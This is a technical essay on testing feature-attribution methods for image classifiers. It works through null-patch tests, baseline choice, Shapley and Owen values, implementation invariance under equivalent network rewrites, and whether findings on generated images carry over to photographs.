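This carries over to real patches with thousands of pixels. On the straight path from the canvas to the image, all the pixels of a patch move towards their final values in proportion, so by the chain rule their integrated gradients add up to the score that the method would give the patch's strength if it were a single variable.

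Kavak and Wachinger (2026), in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, explain where such credit comes from. With the two endpoints fixed, changing the path can't change the total credit, only move it from one feature to another. In the example, patch 1 gains the $k/6$ that patch 2 loses. They also show that the path matters only when features interact. If the output were a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, every path would give the same scores. A deep network is unlikely to have this form, and two patches at half strength may well interact even if they don't at full strength.

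Patch 2 gets no credit on a different path, which fades in patch 1 completely and then patch 2. Only patch 2 changes in the second stage, so it gets $f(1,1) - f(1,0) = 0$. In the opposite order it gets $f(0,1) - f(0,0) = 0$. The average over the two orders is the Shapley value with the patches as players. For $n$ features there are $n!$ such paths, one for each order, and *GRALIS* (2026) credits Ward, Kamkar and Budzik with showing that integrating along all of them gives the Shapley value.

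A tester who wants to hold integrated gradients to a score of zero could generate a stricter kind of null patch. Write $A(sp, tq)$ for output A when $p$ has strength $s$ and $q$ has strength $t$. At each step, the optimiser draws $s$ and $t$ at random between 0 and 1 and adds the penalty

$$\bigl[A(sp, tq) - A(sp)\bigr]^2$$

The two penalties in the original null-patch design are the cases where $t=1$ and $s$ is 0 or 1. If the new penalty is zero for all strengths, A does not depend on the strength of $q$ anywhere along the path, and the integrated gradients of $q$'s pixels must add up to zero. A failure on such a patch would be evidence of a fault in the computation. The stricter condition is harder to meet, and the optimiser might meet it only for pairs of very different classes.

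### Credit from splitting the patch

DeepSHAP has no path of this kind, but it scores individual pixels, while the test treats the whole patch as one feature. The smallest example of this mismatch has three pixels. Pixels 1 and 2 form the patch, and pixel 3 is the active feature. The output is 1 for the coalitions $\{3\}$, $\{2,3\}$ and $\{1,2,3\}$, and 0 for all others.

The patch is null: adding pixels 1 and 2 together leaves the output at 0 when pixel 3 is absent and at 1 when it is present. But pixel 1 on its own cancels the effect of pixel 3, and pixel 2 restores it. The Shapley value averages each pixel's effect over the six orders in which the pixels could arrive:

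| Order of arrival | Effect of pixel 1 | Effect of pixel 2 | Effect of pixel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3, 1, 2 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | −1/6 | 1/3 | 5/6 |

The two pixels of the null patch together get $-\tfrac{1}{6} + \tfrac{1}{3} = \tfrac{1}{6}$. The calculation is exact and no pixel is a null player, so the result breaks no axiom. The extra credit comes from the order 1, 3, 2, in which the active pixel is added when only half of the patch is present, a case the null-patch test does not cover.

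*Towards Attributions of Input Variables in a Coalition* (Zheng, Deng and Zhang, 2023) traces this kind of mismatch to interactions that involve only some members of a group. An interaction is an effect that appears only when certain features are present together, and the Shapley value divides it equally among them. In the example, pixels 1 and 3 have an interaction of $-1$, and all three pixels have an interaction of $+1$. The patch's pixels get one of the two shares of the first interaction and two of the three shares of the second, for a total of $-\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{2}{3} = \tfrac{1}{6}$. If the patch is a single player, it gets half of each interaction, and the two halves cancel.

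Khakzar notes in section 4.3 of the thesis that the Shapley value of a region is not the sum of its pixels' values, and says that much of the literature misses this. The null-patch score in the 2022 paper adds up pixel scores over each patch, so even a perfect approximation would not have guaranteed DeepSHAP a score of zero. Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) state more generally in *Dimensions of Power* that changing how the features are grouped changes the game, so one should never compare scores from different groupings.

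They also describe a way to score single pixels while respecting the groups. The Owen value averages only over orders in which the members of a group arrive consecutively. This excludes the orders 1, 3, 2 and 2, 3, 1 from the table, and averaging the other four rows gives $-\tfrac{1}{4}$, $\tfrac{1}{4}$ and 1. The patch's scores now sum to zero. Its two pixels still have nonzero scores, which is right because either could change the output if the other were missing.

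Generated null patches may be especially prone to this problem. To raise B without changing A, the optimiser probably makes the effects of different pixels on A cancel out. Parts of $q$ could then still have large effects on A, and exact pixel-level Shapley values would reflect those effects.

Sampling Shapley values can test whether splitting the patch into pixels explains DeepSHAP's poor score. With the canvas as the baseline, only the pixels in the two patches differ from it. If each patch has 50 by 50 pixels, there are 5,000 players instead of the roughly 50,000 pixels of a typical input image. The tester can add these pixels to the canvas one at a time in a random order, run the network after each, and average each pixel's effect over many orders. Sarpong and Commey note that this gives an unbiased estimate of the Shapley value, with variance inversely proportional to the number of orders.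 A hundred orders would take 500,000 runs, which is feasible for a few images. If the sampled values for $q$'s pixels add up to a small number and DeepSHAP's do not, splitting the patch does not explain the poor score. Khakzar and colleagues do not report such a comparison.

### One patch, with the canvas as the baseline

The design with one patch and two outputs avoids both problems. The patch $p$ raises A and leaves B unchanged. When the method explains B with the canvas as its baseline, only the pixels of $p$ differ between the baseline and the input. Integrated gradients and the Shapley value give zero to pixels that equal their baseline values, so completeness forces all of the change in B onto the patch:

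$$\sum_{i \in p} a_i = B(p) - B(\varnothing) \approx 0$$

Neither the path nor splitting the patch into pixels can change this total, because no other feature can receive or contribute credit. If B is 0.5 on the canvas and 0.6 with the patch, the signed scores of the patch's pixels must add up to 0.1. If they add up to 3, the method as run does not satisfy completeness. For integrated gradients, the tester should try more steps before drawing that conclusion.

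Large scores that cancel do not refute completeness. Some pixels may raise an output while others lower it by the same amount, so a patch that leaves B unchanged can correctly receive large positive and negative scores. The 2022 score for this design is a correlation across images and does not involve totals, so it could not have detected a violation of completeness.

The argument does not apply to gradients, guided backpropagation or GradCAM, which are not guaranteed to satisfy completeness, so the sum of their scores has no required value. It also fails for variants of integrated gradients that follow a curved path. Kavak and Wachinger point out that such a path can move a pixel away from its baseline value and back, and that the pixel may gain credit along the way. A background pixel could then get $+2$ while the patch gets $-2$, and completeness would still hold.

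With two patches, completeness constrains the attributions much less. If A is 0 on the canvas and 10 on the image, the attributions to the two patches must sum to 10. A method that assigns 5 to each patch satisfies completeness just as well as one that assigns all 10 to the active patch.

### When the method uses another baseline

All of this assumed that the method measures contributions against the canvas. If it uses black instead, a null patch may get credit for a simpler reason. Take a patch with one pixel whose value is 0.9, on a canvas where that pixel is 0.5, and let

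$$A(x) = 4\,\min(x,\; 0.5)$$

The output is 2 both on the canvas and with the patch, so the patch is null. Black has the value 0, and A is 0 there. Integrated gradients attributes 0 to the pixel when the baseline is the canvas and 2 when it is black. Both attributions are correct, because changing the pixel from 0.5 to 0.9 doesn't change the output, while changing it from 0 to 0.9 raises the output by 2.

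Gevaert and Saeys make the same point in general terms: a variable with no influence under one method's way of removing features may have influence under another's. Sarpong and Commey give the example of $x_1 x_2$ at the input $(1,1)$. With the baseline $(0,0)$, integrated gradients attributes $1/2$ to each variable, but with $(1,0)$ it attributes $0$ to $x_1$ and $1$ to $x_2$. They regard both results as valid because the two baselines correspond to different questions.

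Khakzar and colleagues make each patch null relative to the canvas, but the method under test may not measure against the same canvas. They say that their score considers only the patches and not the background, but ignoring the background cannot correct credit that the method has already given to $q$ for differing from black.

If a method satisfies completeness, the sum of its attributions over the whole image shows which baseline the software used. Suppose A is 10.6 for the finished image, 0.5 for the canvas and $-1.5$ for a black image. The sum should then be 10.1 if the baseline was the canvas and 12.1 if it was the black image.

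The baseline should also be the exact canvas the patch was made for, not just noise of the same kind, because the patch may be null only on that canvas. For both integrated gradients and DeepSHAP, the tester should therefore pass in that image alone, without averaging over several baselines. Kavak and Wachinger found that integrated gradients averaged over several random noise baselines ranked first among 15 methods on seven of their nine measures, which is some reassurance that a noise baseline does not handicap the method.

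The gradient and guided backpropagation have no baseline, so a mismatch cannot excuse their results.

### Why the failure still matters to a user

A defender of the test can accept all of these objections and still say that a heatmap that highlights a null patch is misleading. Covering the patch would not change the output, but someone looking at the heatmap will think that it would, and that the patch helped to produce the output. The viewer does not see the path or the half-patches that justify the credit, and has probably never heard of them.

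I find this reply convincing. Sundararajan and colleagues justify baselines by comparing attribution to blame. By that comparison, a score of $-0.5$ is a poor answer for a feature whose absence changes nothing, even though the formula is correct. In the thesis, Khakzar worries that clinicians might take a gradient map for an explanation without knowing what a gradient reflects, and so trust a diagnosis that rests on irrelevant features.

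Researchers who choose a method with a particular question in mind can reasonably be expected to learn what it measures. Gevaert and Saeys take roughly this view of their own axioms, which they offer as descriptions of what a method guarantees, not as conditions every method must meet. This doesn't help much when the software shows only a coloured overlay and the user's question is about removal.

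The reply does change the test's target from the null-player axiom to the claim that removing a bright region would change the output. This claim is weaker, and a tester can check it for any of the nine methods, including those that were never claimed to satisfy an axiom. The tester still has to specify how to remove a region, because covering a null patch with black could change the output even if restoring the noise does not.

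### Finding the cause

*Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) ran a similar test in the opposite direction on models of house prices and wine quality. It changed the features that an attribution method had ranked lowest, which should have had little effect. On average, 26–33% of these features still affected the predictions or the explanations by more than the tolerance. The paper does not conclude that the rankings were wrong, because every feature might matter somewhat, which a ranking can't show, and a feature that matters little over the whole dataset may still interact with others for particular inputs.

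A failed null-patch test calls for the same patience, but the tester is in a better position because the four outputs are known and the network is available for more runs. It makes sense to start with the quickest checks. Suppose integrated gradients gives the null patch 30% of the credit. The exact Shapley value with the two patches as players gives it 1%, so the patch's imperfection explains almost nothing. Passing in the canvas as the baseline lowers the figure to 12%, so most of the problem was a baseline mismatch. Raising the number of steps from 50 to 300 lowers it to 11%. The rest comes from the path, because a correct program gives $q$ only its measured effect when the patches fade in one after the other. In this case, publishing the 30% figure would have misrepresented the method, although 11% might still bother a user.

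For DeepSHAP, the tester would check the sampled pixel values instead of making the last two checks. For the gradient, the tester has little to check besides the residual and the choice of logit or probability, since the gradient marks null patches because it measures something other than the effect of removing them.

| What the tester sees | Likely cause | Check that separates it from the others |
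|---|---|---|
| The null patch gets less credit in images where its residual is smaller. | Residual: the patch is not quite null. | Compute the exact Shapley value with the two patches as players. The residual explains no more credit than this for a method that approximates Shapley values. |
| The attributions add up to the output minus its value for black, or for other noise. | Baseline: the method does not measure against the canvas. | Pass in the exact canvas and run the method again. The credit should fall. |
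| Accurate pixel-level Shapley values also add up to a clear score for the null patch. | Grouping: parts of the patch have effects that the whole does not. | Make the patch one player, or compute Owen values. The patch's total should fall to about zero. |
| Integrated gradients credits the null patch with the canvas as its baseline, and more steps make no difference. | Path: the patch matters at partial strength. | Fade in the patches one after the other. The credit should fall to the measured effect. |
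| The credit changes with more steps, or differs from an accurate value of the same quantity. | Approximation: the software does not compute what the formula defines. | Add steps for integrated gradients. For DeepSHAP, compare with Shapley values from randomly ordered pixels. |
| The credit survives the other checks, or the method has no baseline and no claim to measure removal. | Method: its scores do not measure the effect of removing a patch. | Repeat the test with new patches and classes, keeping the signs of the scores, to see whether the failure is systematic. |

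## Testing implementation invariance with pairs of equivalent networks

Implementation invariance requires that two networks computing the same function receive the same attributions, so testing it takes a pair of networks, whereas every test so far explains only one. As Lundstrom and Razaviyayn state the axiom, a method's scores may depend on the network only through its output for each input. No arrangement of patches can test this on one network, because that network's heatmap doesn't show what attributions a differently built network with the same outputs would have received. Khakzar and colleagues did not include the axiom in their 2022 experiments.

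A tester can check implementation invariance without knowing the correct attribution map. If two networks give the same output for every input, but the method produces different maps for them on the same input, the method breaks the axiom.

### Two networks that compute one function

Sundararajan and colleagues show that DeepLIFT and LRP break the axiom, using two small networks:

$$f(x_1,x_2) = \text{ReLU}\bigl(\text{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \text{ReLU}(x_2)\bigr)$$

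$$g(x_1,x_2) = \text{ReLU}\bigl(\text{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \text{ReLU}(x_2)\bigr)$$

The only difference is that $f$ subtracts the 1 after the ReLU on $x_1$, and $g$ subtracts it before. If $x_1 \geq 1$, then $\text{ReLU}(x_1) - 1$ and $\text{ReLU}(x_1 - 1)$ both equal $x_1 - 1$, and the rest of the calculation is identical. If $x_1 < 1$, the first is negative and the second is zero. Subtracting $\text{ReLU}(x_2)$, which is never negative, cannot make either positive, so the outer ReLU returns 0 in both networks. The two functions are therefore equal everywhere.

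Take the input $(3, 1)$ and the baseline $(0, 0)$, between which the output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients follows the points $(3t, t)$, where the output of either network is $\text{ReLU}(2t - 1)$. It is flat for the first half of the path. In the second half, the gradient is 1 for $x_1$ and $-1$ for $x_2$, which gives

$$\text{IG}_1 = 3 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 1.5, \qquad \text{IG}_2 = 1 \times \bigl(-\tfrac{1}{2}\bigr) = -0.5$$

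for both networks.

For each ReLU, DeepLIFT's standard rule, Rescale, computes the ratio of the change in the unit's output to the change in its input, both measured from the baseline. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) proved in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* that an input's score is its change from the baseline multiplied by the weights and ratios along each path to the output, summed over all paths.

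| Network | ReLU | Its input, from baseline to input | Its output | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f$ | on $x_1$ | 0 to 3 | 0 to 3 | 1 |
| $f$ | on $x_2$ | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 1 |
| $f$ | outer | −1 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 1/2 |
| $g$ | on $x_1 - 1$ | −1 to 2 | 0 to 2 | 2/3 |
| $g$ | on $x_2$ | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 1 |
| $g$ | outer | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 1 |

On $f$, $x_1$ gets $3 \times 1 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 1.5$ and $x_2$ gets $1 \times 1 \times (-1) \times \tfrac{1}{2} = -0.5$. On $g$, $x_1$ gets $3 \times \tfrac{2}{3} \times 1 = 2$ and $x_2$ gets $-1$.

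Checking completeness would not reveal the problem, because both pairs of scores add up to 1. Testing only $f$ would also miss it, because DeepLIFT, integrated gradients and the Shapley value all give $(1.5, -0.5)$ there.

For LRP, the result depends on whether the constant $-1$ receives a share of the score. If each unit divides its score only among its inputs, LRP gives the same two answers as DeepLIFT. In the version that Ancona and colleagues analyse, the constant also receives a share. They prove that this version equals the gradient multiplied by the input on networks whose only nonlinear units are ReLUs. It therefore gives $(3, -1)$ for both $f$ and $g$ and passes the test, although its scores add up to 2 instead of 1.

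### Why the scores differ

In $f$, the outer ReLU is flat for part of the way, and its ratio of $\tfrac{1}{2}$ reduces the credit for both variables. In $g$, the ReLU on $x_1$ has the flat part instead, so only the credit for $x_1$ is reduced and $x_2$ still gets the full $-1$.

Gradients satisfy implementation invariance because the chain rule gives the same derivative however a function is broken into steps. DeepLIFT applies the same rule to ratios of finite changes, where it doesn't hold in general. It does hold for a single chain of quantities, because the intermediate changes cancel, although Sundararajan and colleagues write the failure as an inequality for that case. The rule fails when a unit combines several inputs, because DeepLIFT then uses one ratio for all of them.

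It is less clear how much this matters in practice. Sarpong and Commey note that DeepLIFT approaches integrated gradients as the change in the input becomes small, and Ancona and colleagues found it a good approximation of integrated gradients in most of their experiments, especially with simple models. When DeepLIFT is close to integrated gradients on both versions of a network, its two maps must also be close to each other, because integrated gradients gives both versions the same map.

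### The procedure for a real network

Training a second network will not produce an equivalent one. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* compares explanations across models that predict about equally well, but such models may rely on different features, and then different explanations can all be right. The tester has to rewrite the network instead:

1. Put the network $F$ in evaluation mode and make a copy $G$. Change the copy's weights or structure in a way that, by algebra, cannot change its function.
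2. Run both on many inputs, including the baseline and images between the baseline and the input. The outputs should differ only by rounding error, and the difference should shrink with higher-precision numbers. If it doesn't, the rewrite has a bug.
3. Run the attribution method on both networks with the same output, baseline, number of steps and random draws.
4. Compare the raw scores, before any rescaling for display:

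$$d = \frac{\sum_i |a_i(F) - a_i(G)|}{\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i \bigl(|a_i(F)| + |a_i(G)|\bigr)}$$

5. If the method is random, also run it twice on $F$ with different draws, to see how large $d$ gets without any rewrite.

For DeepLIFT on $f$ and $g$, the scores differ by 0.5 each and $d = 1/2.5 = 0.4$.

If a method uses only outputs and gradients, proving that it satisfies the axiom takes a few lines, as in *Path-Weighted Integrated Gradients for Interpretable Dementia Classification* (2025), and the paired test then checks the software. But some proofs have conditions that the tester must reproduce in step 3. *Frequency-Aware Model Parameter Explorer* satisfies the axiom only if both networks get the same random draws and are differentiable at the points it visits. Cai and Wunder (2024), in *On Gradient-like Explanation under a Black-box Setting*, estimate gradients by querying a network with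 noisy inputs, and their guarantee requires enough samples. Michiels, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Integrated Gradients*, choose the integration path using a second model that predicts some features from others. They prove the axiom only under conditions on that model and on the assumed causal graph. If a tester retrained the second model between the two runs, the maps could differ for reasons unrelated to the rewrite.

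### What each rewrite can catch

Passing the test means little if rewriting the network could not have changed the method's scores. The simplest rewrite multiplies a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number $s$ and divides its outgoing weights by $s$. *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (2026) describes this rescaling, which leaves the network's function unchanged because $\text{ReLU}(sz) = s\,\text{ReLU}(z)$.

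DeepLIFT always passes this test. Rescaling multiplies the changes in the unit's input and output by $s$, so their ratio stays the same, and the $s$ in the incoming weights cancels the $1/s$ in the outgoing ones. Finding $d = 0$ on a million images after rescaling every unit in a network would therefore be no evidence against the counterexample above. Other tools can fail the same test. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026), a paper on pruning networks, shows that rescaling can arbitrarily reorder a ranking of hidden units by the variance of their activations, since $s = 10$ multiplies a unit's variance by 100.

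More generally, replacing a function of one number $z$ with any equivalent function of $z$ doesn't change DeepLIFT's scores. Examples include splitting a unit into two copies with half the outgoing weight each, or inserting an identity layer by replacing $z$ with $\text{ReLU}(z) - \text{ReLU}(-z)$. The scores stay the same because the ratios inside the replacement must combine to the same total change in output per change in $z$.

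Guided backpropagation fails on the identity layer. For the network $y = -x$ at $x = 1$, it gives a score of $-1$. If we rewrite the network as $y = \text{ReLU}(-x) - \text{ReLU}(x)$, the unit on the left is off and the one on the right receives a negative signal, which guided backpropagation blocks, so the score becomes 0. The plain gradient remains $-1$. (At exactly $x = 0$ even the gradient can go wrong, because software usually takes the slope of a ReLU at zero to be zero.)

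The table compares four rewrites. The last column covers versions of LRP that pass credit only to positive contributions. The DeepLIFT column applies to software that treats batch normalisation as an ordinary linear step.

| Rewrite | Gradient, integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation | DeepLIFT (Rescale) | LRP (positive contributions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescale or duplicate a ReLU unit | Same | Same | Same | Same |
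| Fold batch normalisation into the layer before it | Same | Same | Same | Can change |
| Replace $z$ with $\text{ReLU}(z) - \text{ReLU}(-z)$ | Same | Can change | Same | Can change |
| Move a constant, as from $f$ to $g$ | Same | Same | Can change | Same |

To show that DeepLIFT violates implementation invariance, a rewrite must change how the network combines several values. Max pooling, which many image networks use to keep only the largest of several neighbouring values, is a natural place to do this. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn note that $\max(a,b) = \text{ReLU}(a-b) + b$, so a tester can build the maximum of three values as $\max(\max(a,b),c)$ or as $\max(a,\max(b,c))$. With the baseline at $(0,2,0)$ and the input at $(4,0,1)$, DeepLIFT gives $(2.67, -0.67, 0)$ for the first version and $(2.40, -0.53, 0.13)$ for the second.

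A tester can also take any network and add a branch that computes $k(f - g)$ from two of its inputs. The branch always outputs zero, but at the values used above it moves $0.5k$ of DeepLIFT's credit from one input to the other. With $k = 100$, the shift is 50. Such a branch can change DeepLIFT's attributions for any network without changing the network's output. But nobody would build one, so the size of the shift isn't evidence about networks in use.

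GradCAM, which had the best results overall in 2022, is not invariant either. Suppose we add 1 to every cell of every grid in a ResNet's last convolutional layer and lower the next layer's biases to compensate. The outputs and gradients stay the same, so each grid keeps its weight, but the whole map shifts by the sum of the weights. Methods that use a hidden layer can generally fail in the same way. *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths* (2026) acknowledges that its own method breaks the axiom because equivalent networks can represent the same input differently in their hidden layers.

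### Using generated inputs to find the largest difference

The two maps should agree on every input, so the tester can use any image, but many images may not show the difference. For example, at $(3, 0)$, DeepLIFT gives $(2, 0)$ on both $f$ and $g$. At $(10, 8)$, it gives $(5, -4)$ on $f$ and $(9, -8)$ on $g$. The output is 1 at both $(3, 1)$ and $(10, 8)$, but $d$ rises from 0.4 at the first point to 0.62 at the second.

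An optimiser can search for such inputs by adjusting the pixels to increase $d$, with a penalty that keeps the output near a chosen value. Without the penalty, the optimiser might produce images on which the output is close to its baseline value, where even large differences in the scores would be hard to interpret.

The search is harder for guided backpropagation because its map in a ReLU network changes only in jumps, so the optimiser has no gradient to follow. The tester can use a smooth approximation to the ReLU during the search, or try many random images, and then measure $d$ on the original pair of networks.

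The optimiser may also find an image whose maps differ only because of rounding. If a unit's input is almost exactly zero, rounding can turn the unit on in one network and off in the other. The tester should therefore repeat steps 2 to 4 in higher precision for any image the search finds. If the maps still differ, the method violates the axiom, but the image is a worst case, so the tester should also report the average $d$ on images that the optimiser did not choose.

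### Folding batch normalisation before LRP

The most extensive experiments with equivalent networks come from people trying to improve LRP. After training, batch normalisation applies fixed constants to each value $z$: it computes $k(z - \mu) + \beta$, where $\mu$ is a stored mean, $\beta$ a learned shift, and $k$ a learned scale divided by a stored standard deviation. If the layer before it computes $z = w \cdot x + b$, one layer can do the work of both:

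$$w_{\text{new}} = k\,w, \qquad b_{\text{new}} = k(b - \mu) + \beta$$

Folding can change LRP's scores greatly because $k$ may be negative. For example, suppose a layer computes $z = 2x_1 - x_2$ at the input $(1,1)$, and the normalisation after it computes $-z + 3$. If the software passes LRP's scores through the normalisation unchanged, a rule that credits only positive contributions gives all the credit to $x_1$. After folding, the layer computes $-2x_1 + x_2 + 3$, and the same rule gives all the credit to $x_2$, provided the constant gets no share.

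*Breaking Batch Normalization for better explainability of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) folded these layers before running LRP. Pahde, Yolcu and colleagues extended this idea, known as canonization, to more complicated networks in *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* (2022). In DenseNet, a ReLU sits between the normalisation and the next convolution, so they first swapped the normalisation and the ReLU, giving the ReLU a new threshold. They warn that folding a normalisation into the layer after it can fail when the convolution pads the edges of its input, because the correct bias then varies with position. Comparing the outputs in step 2 would catch this error.

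The tests covered LRP and a close relative, excitation backprop, on four networks with up to 640 images from each of 50 ImageNet classes. The faithfulness score, from a deletion test, is how far the output falls when the top-ranked regions are blurred, so higher is better. On DenseNet-121, folding raised excitation backprop's score from 0.15 to 0.31. On EfficientNet-B0, it lowered one LRP variant's score from 0.29 to 0.20. On ResNet-18, the same variant's score stayed at 0.32, but the share of its credit inside annotators' boxes rose from 0.69 to 0.75, so its maps must have changed there too.

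Since folding does not change the network's function, these changes come only from the implementation. They probably understate the problem, because Pahde and colleagues tested whether folding improves the maps, not how much it changes them, and two very different maps can have the same faithfulness score. Pahde and colleagues left out gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation because folding does not affect them. But other rewrites can affect guided backpropagation, as the identity layer shows.

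### When the rewrite changes the input

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, ran a similar experiment in which the two networks took different inputs. They trained a network on handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. To make the second network, they subtracted 1 from every pixel and changed the first layer's biases to cancel the shift, so both networks gave the same output for each digit. Gradients and guided backpropagation produced identical maps for the two networks. LRP, gradient times input, and integrated gradients with a baseline of zero produced different maps.

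I think the integrated gradients maps differed because the baselines didn't match, not because the method is faulty. Zero means black for the original network but white for the shifted one, so the method compared the same image with black in one case and white in the other. When Kindermans and colleagues used black as the baseline for both, the maps agreed. The maps still differed when they added a checkerboard pattern to every image instead of a constant, but they would have agreed if the baseline had received the same pattern. Anyone who folds the usual pixel normalisation into a network's first layer has to convert the baseline in the same way.

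### Is the axiom desirable?

Sundararajan and colleagues argue that attribution means assigning credit for the output to the input, and that this definition doesn't involve the implementation. Training may also reach either of two sets of weights for the same function, depending on its random starting point, and it would be undesirable for the explanation to depend on which. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023), which proposes a measure of a network's complexity, makes a similar argument about rescaling. It calls such freedoms "superfluous" and says that ideally they should not affect our tools.

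LRP comes from a different view, which Pahde and colleagues call message passing. The explanation follows signals through the network, so it depends on the network's structure by design. This dependence is defensible because $f$ and $g$ give the same outputs but respond differently to internal changes. If we halve the output of the ReLU on $x_1$, then at the input $(3,0)$ $f$ falls from 2 to 0.5, while $g$ falls from 2 to 1. Someone who wants to prune or edit a network needs to know about such differences.

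But scores for the inputs convey them poorly. A developer cannot tell from DeepLIFT's $(2, -1)$ where $g$ subtracts its constant, but might be able to from scores for the hidden units. People looking at a heatmap usually want to know which pixels drove the output, which is a question about the function. So I think the axiom is right for heatmaps and wrong for tools that describe a network's internal parts. Sarpong and Commey are more neutral and treat choosing a method as choosing which axioms to keep. That is reasonable if users know what they are giving up. But software often folds batch normalisation to make a finished network run faster, and few users would expect this to change their heatmaps.

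Canonization is a compromise that keeps LRP's rules but applies them to a standard form of the network. This makes the method invariant only to the rewrites that canonization undoes. For example, $f$ and $g$ contain no batch normalisation, so folding leaves them unchanged and DeepLIFT still gives them different scores. Pahde and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they describe it as the canonical form of all models that compute the same function.

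## Whether results on generated inputs hold for natural ones

A generated image of two coloured patches on noise can show that an attribution method violates an axiom just as well as a photograph can. But most users of attribution methods want to know how a method will behave on photographs, which look different from these generated images.

The test uses less realistic inputs in exchange for more control. The effects it measures are those of the network being explained, whatever that network has learned. Khakzar and colleagues point out that the test would work even on a network with random weights, although the patches would then not resemble anything recognizable. The drawback is that training did not shape how the network handles such images, so they may pass through units that photographs seldom use. The test will exaggerate a method's faults if they occur mainly in those units, and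 miss them if they occur mainly in the units that photographs do use.

### Different routes to the same output

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, tested whether a network processes optimised images in the same way as photographs. They optimised 10 images for each of 10 randomly chosen classes, using Inception-V1, a convolutional classifier trained on ImageNet. At every layer, they used a rank correlation to compare the activations from an optimised image with those from photographs of the same class. They rescaled the result so that 1 meant the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 meant the similarity between two photographs of different classes.

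In the first two thirds of the layers, the optimised images scored roughly 0, meaning that an optimised "cat" resembled a photographed cat no more than it resembled a photographed pizza. The score rose only in the last third.

An ordinary change of dataset does not explain this. Geirhos and colleagues repeated the comparison with ImageNet-V2, a newer set of photographs of the same classes, and with NINCO, which contains only objects from outside those classes. In both datasets, two photographs of the same class were still much more alike than an optimised image and a photograph, except in the last few layers.

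They also built a network in which the two routes are completely separate. They added a unit that responds to feathers in photographs but to doughnuts while someone is optimising an image for it. A small classifier inside the circuit tells the two situations apart with 99.49% accuracy. Giving the whole last layer such circuits lowered the network's accuracy on photographs only from 69.1% to 68.7%. Suppose a tester generated a patch for the feather unit, and the circuit classified the image as artificial. The patch would look like a doughnut, and the tester would measure its effect correctly, but the scores would describe how each attribution method handles the doughnut route, which photographs almost never take. Nobody expects to find this circuit in an ordinary network, but it proves that measurements can be correct for generated inputs and still not hold for natural ones.

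Geirhos and colleagues optimised whole images to maximise an output, and found that such images usually activate units far more strongly than any photograph does. The patches in the 2022 test may be less extreme than these images. A tester can avoid some of this excess activation by holding the output at a fixed value, such as the median logit for correctly classified photographs of the class.

### Painting on a black image

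Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, found that an optimiser can make a network predict almost any class from an all-black image. They were studying masks that blend each pixel of an image with a reference colour, which they optimised to score as high as possible on the insertion test. They ran this optimisation on the black image for each of the 999 classes other than the one the network already predicted. The target class became the network's top prediction for 92.8% of targets on AlexNet, 97.1% on ResNet50 and 100% on ConvNeXt-Tiny, which are all convolutional networks, and for 99.5% on DeiT-Small, an image transformer.

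However, the image does not stay black. The reference was zero in the network's normalised input, which normally corresponds to the average colour of the training images, a dull grey, so the mask could produce a pattern in shades between black and grey. This makes the result less mysterious but just as relevant here, because a patch generator can use any colours.

A second experiment tested directly whether masked images produced the prediction through the same channels as the full photographs. For each photograph, Zhang and McMillan found the channels near the end of the network that supported its prediction, removing one at a time until the probability of the class had halved. They then set those channels to zero and ran the insertion test again. The unconstrained masks kept 79% of their insertion score on VGG16 and 82% on ResNet50, while the other attribution methods kept between 36% and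 46%. Zeroing the same number of random channels left the score almost unchanged, so the drop depended on which channels were removed. The unconstrained masks had therefore produced the same output mostly through other channels.

Optimisation alone doesn't necessarily cause this. Extremal perturbation also optimises a mask, yet only 37% and 41% of its score survived, possibly because its masks are smooth. The deep image prior might similarly keep patches closer to the usual route, but nobody seems to have measured this.

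A tester could measure it as follows. There is no original photograph to take the channels from, so the tester would select a set $C$ of channels that support class A in photographs of that class. The share of the patch's effect that survives without them is

$$\rho_p = \frac{A_{-C}(p) - A_{-C}(\varnothing)}{A(p) - A(\varnothing)}$$

where $A_{-C}$ is the output with those channels at zero. Suppose a generated patch raises A by 10 logits normally and by 8 without the channels, while squares cut from photographs fall from 10 to 4. The generated patch then depends much less on the channels that photographs use. The comparison matters more than either number, because, as Zhang and McMillan warn, zeroing channels can itself put a network into an unnatural state.

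### Which attribution methods this affects

The exact Shapley value with the patches as players depends only on the network's outputs, so it can't be wrong because the network computed those outputs in an unusual way. Extremal perturbation also judges its masks by the output alone. Methods that read internal activations are more likely to be affected by unusual computation.

IBA replaces activations with noise, and implementations usually estimate the mean and spread of that noise from photographs. If a patch produces activations far outside the normal range, noise that would hide a photograph's features may not hide the patch. IBA's results on generated inputs could therefore be better or worse than its results on photographs.

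GradCAM is better placed, at least on a ResNet. After the last convolutional layer, a ResNet averages each grid over its positions and takes a weighted sum:

$$A = b + \sum_k w_k \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_u G_k(u)$$

Here $G_k(u)$ is the value of grid $k$ at position $u$, and $n$ is the number of positions. GradCAM weights each grid by its gradient, which is proportional to $w_k$. So before GradCAM discards negative values, its map divides the logit (minus the constant $b$) among the positions, up to a scale factor. This algebra holds for a photograph of a dog as well as for patches on noise, which is a reason to expect GradCAM's good results to carry over to natural images. The argument does not apply to earlier layers or to networks such as VGG16, which have several more layers after the grids. Each position also responds to a large area of the image, so the map cannot show exactly which pixels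 produced the value there.

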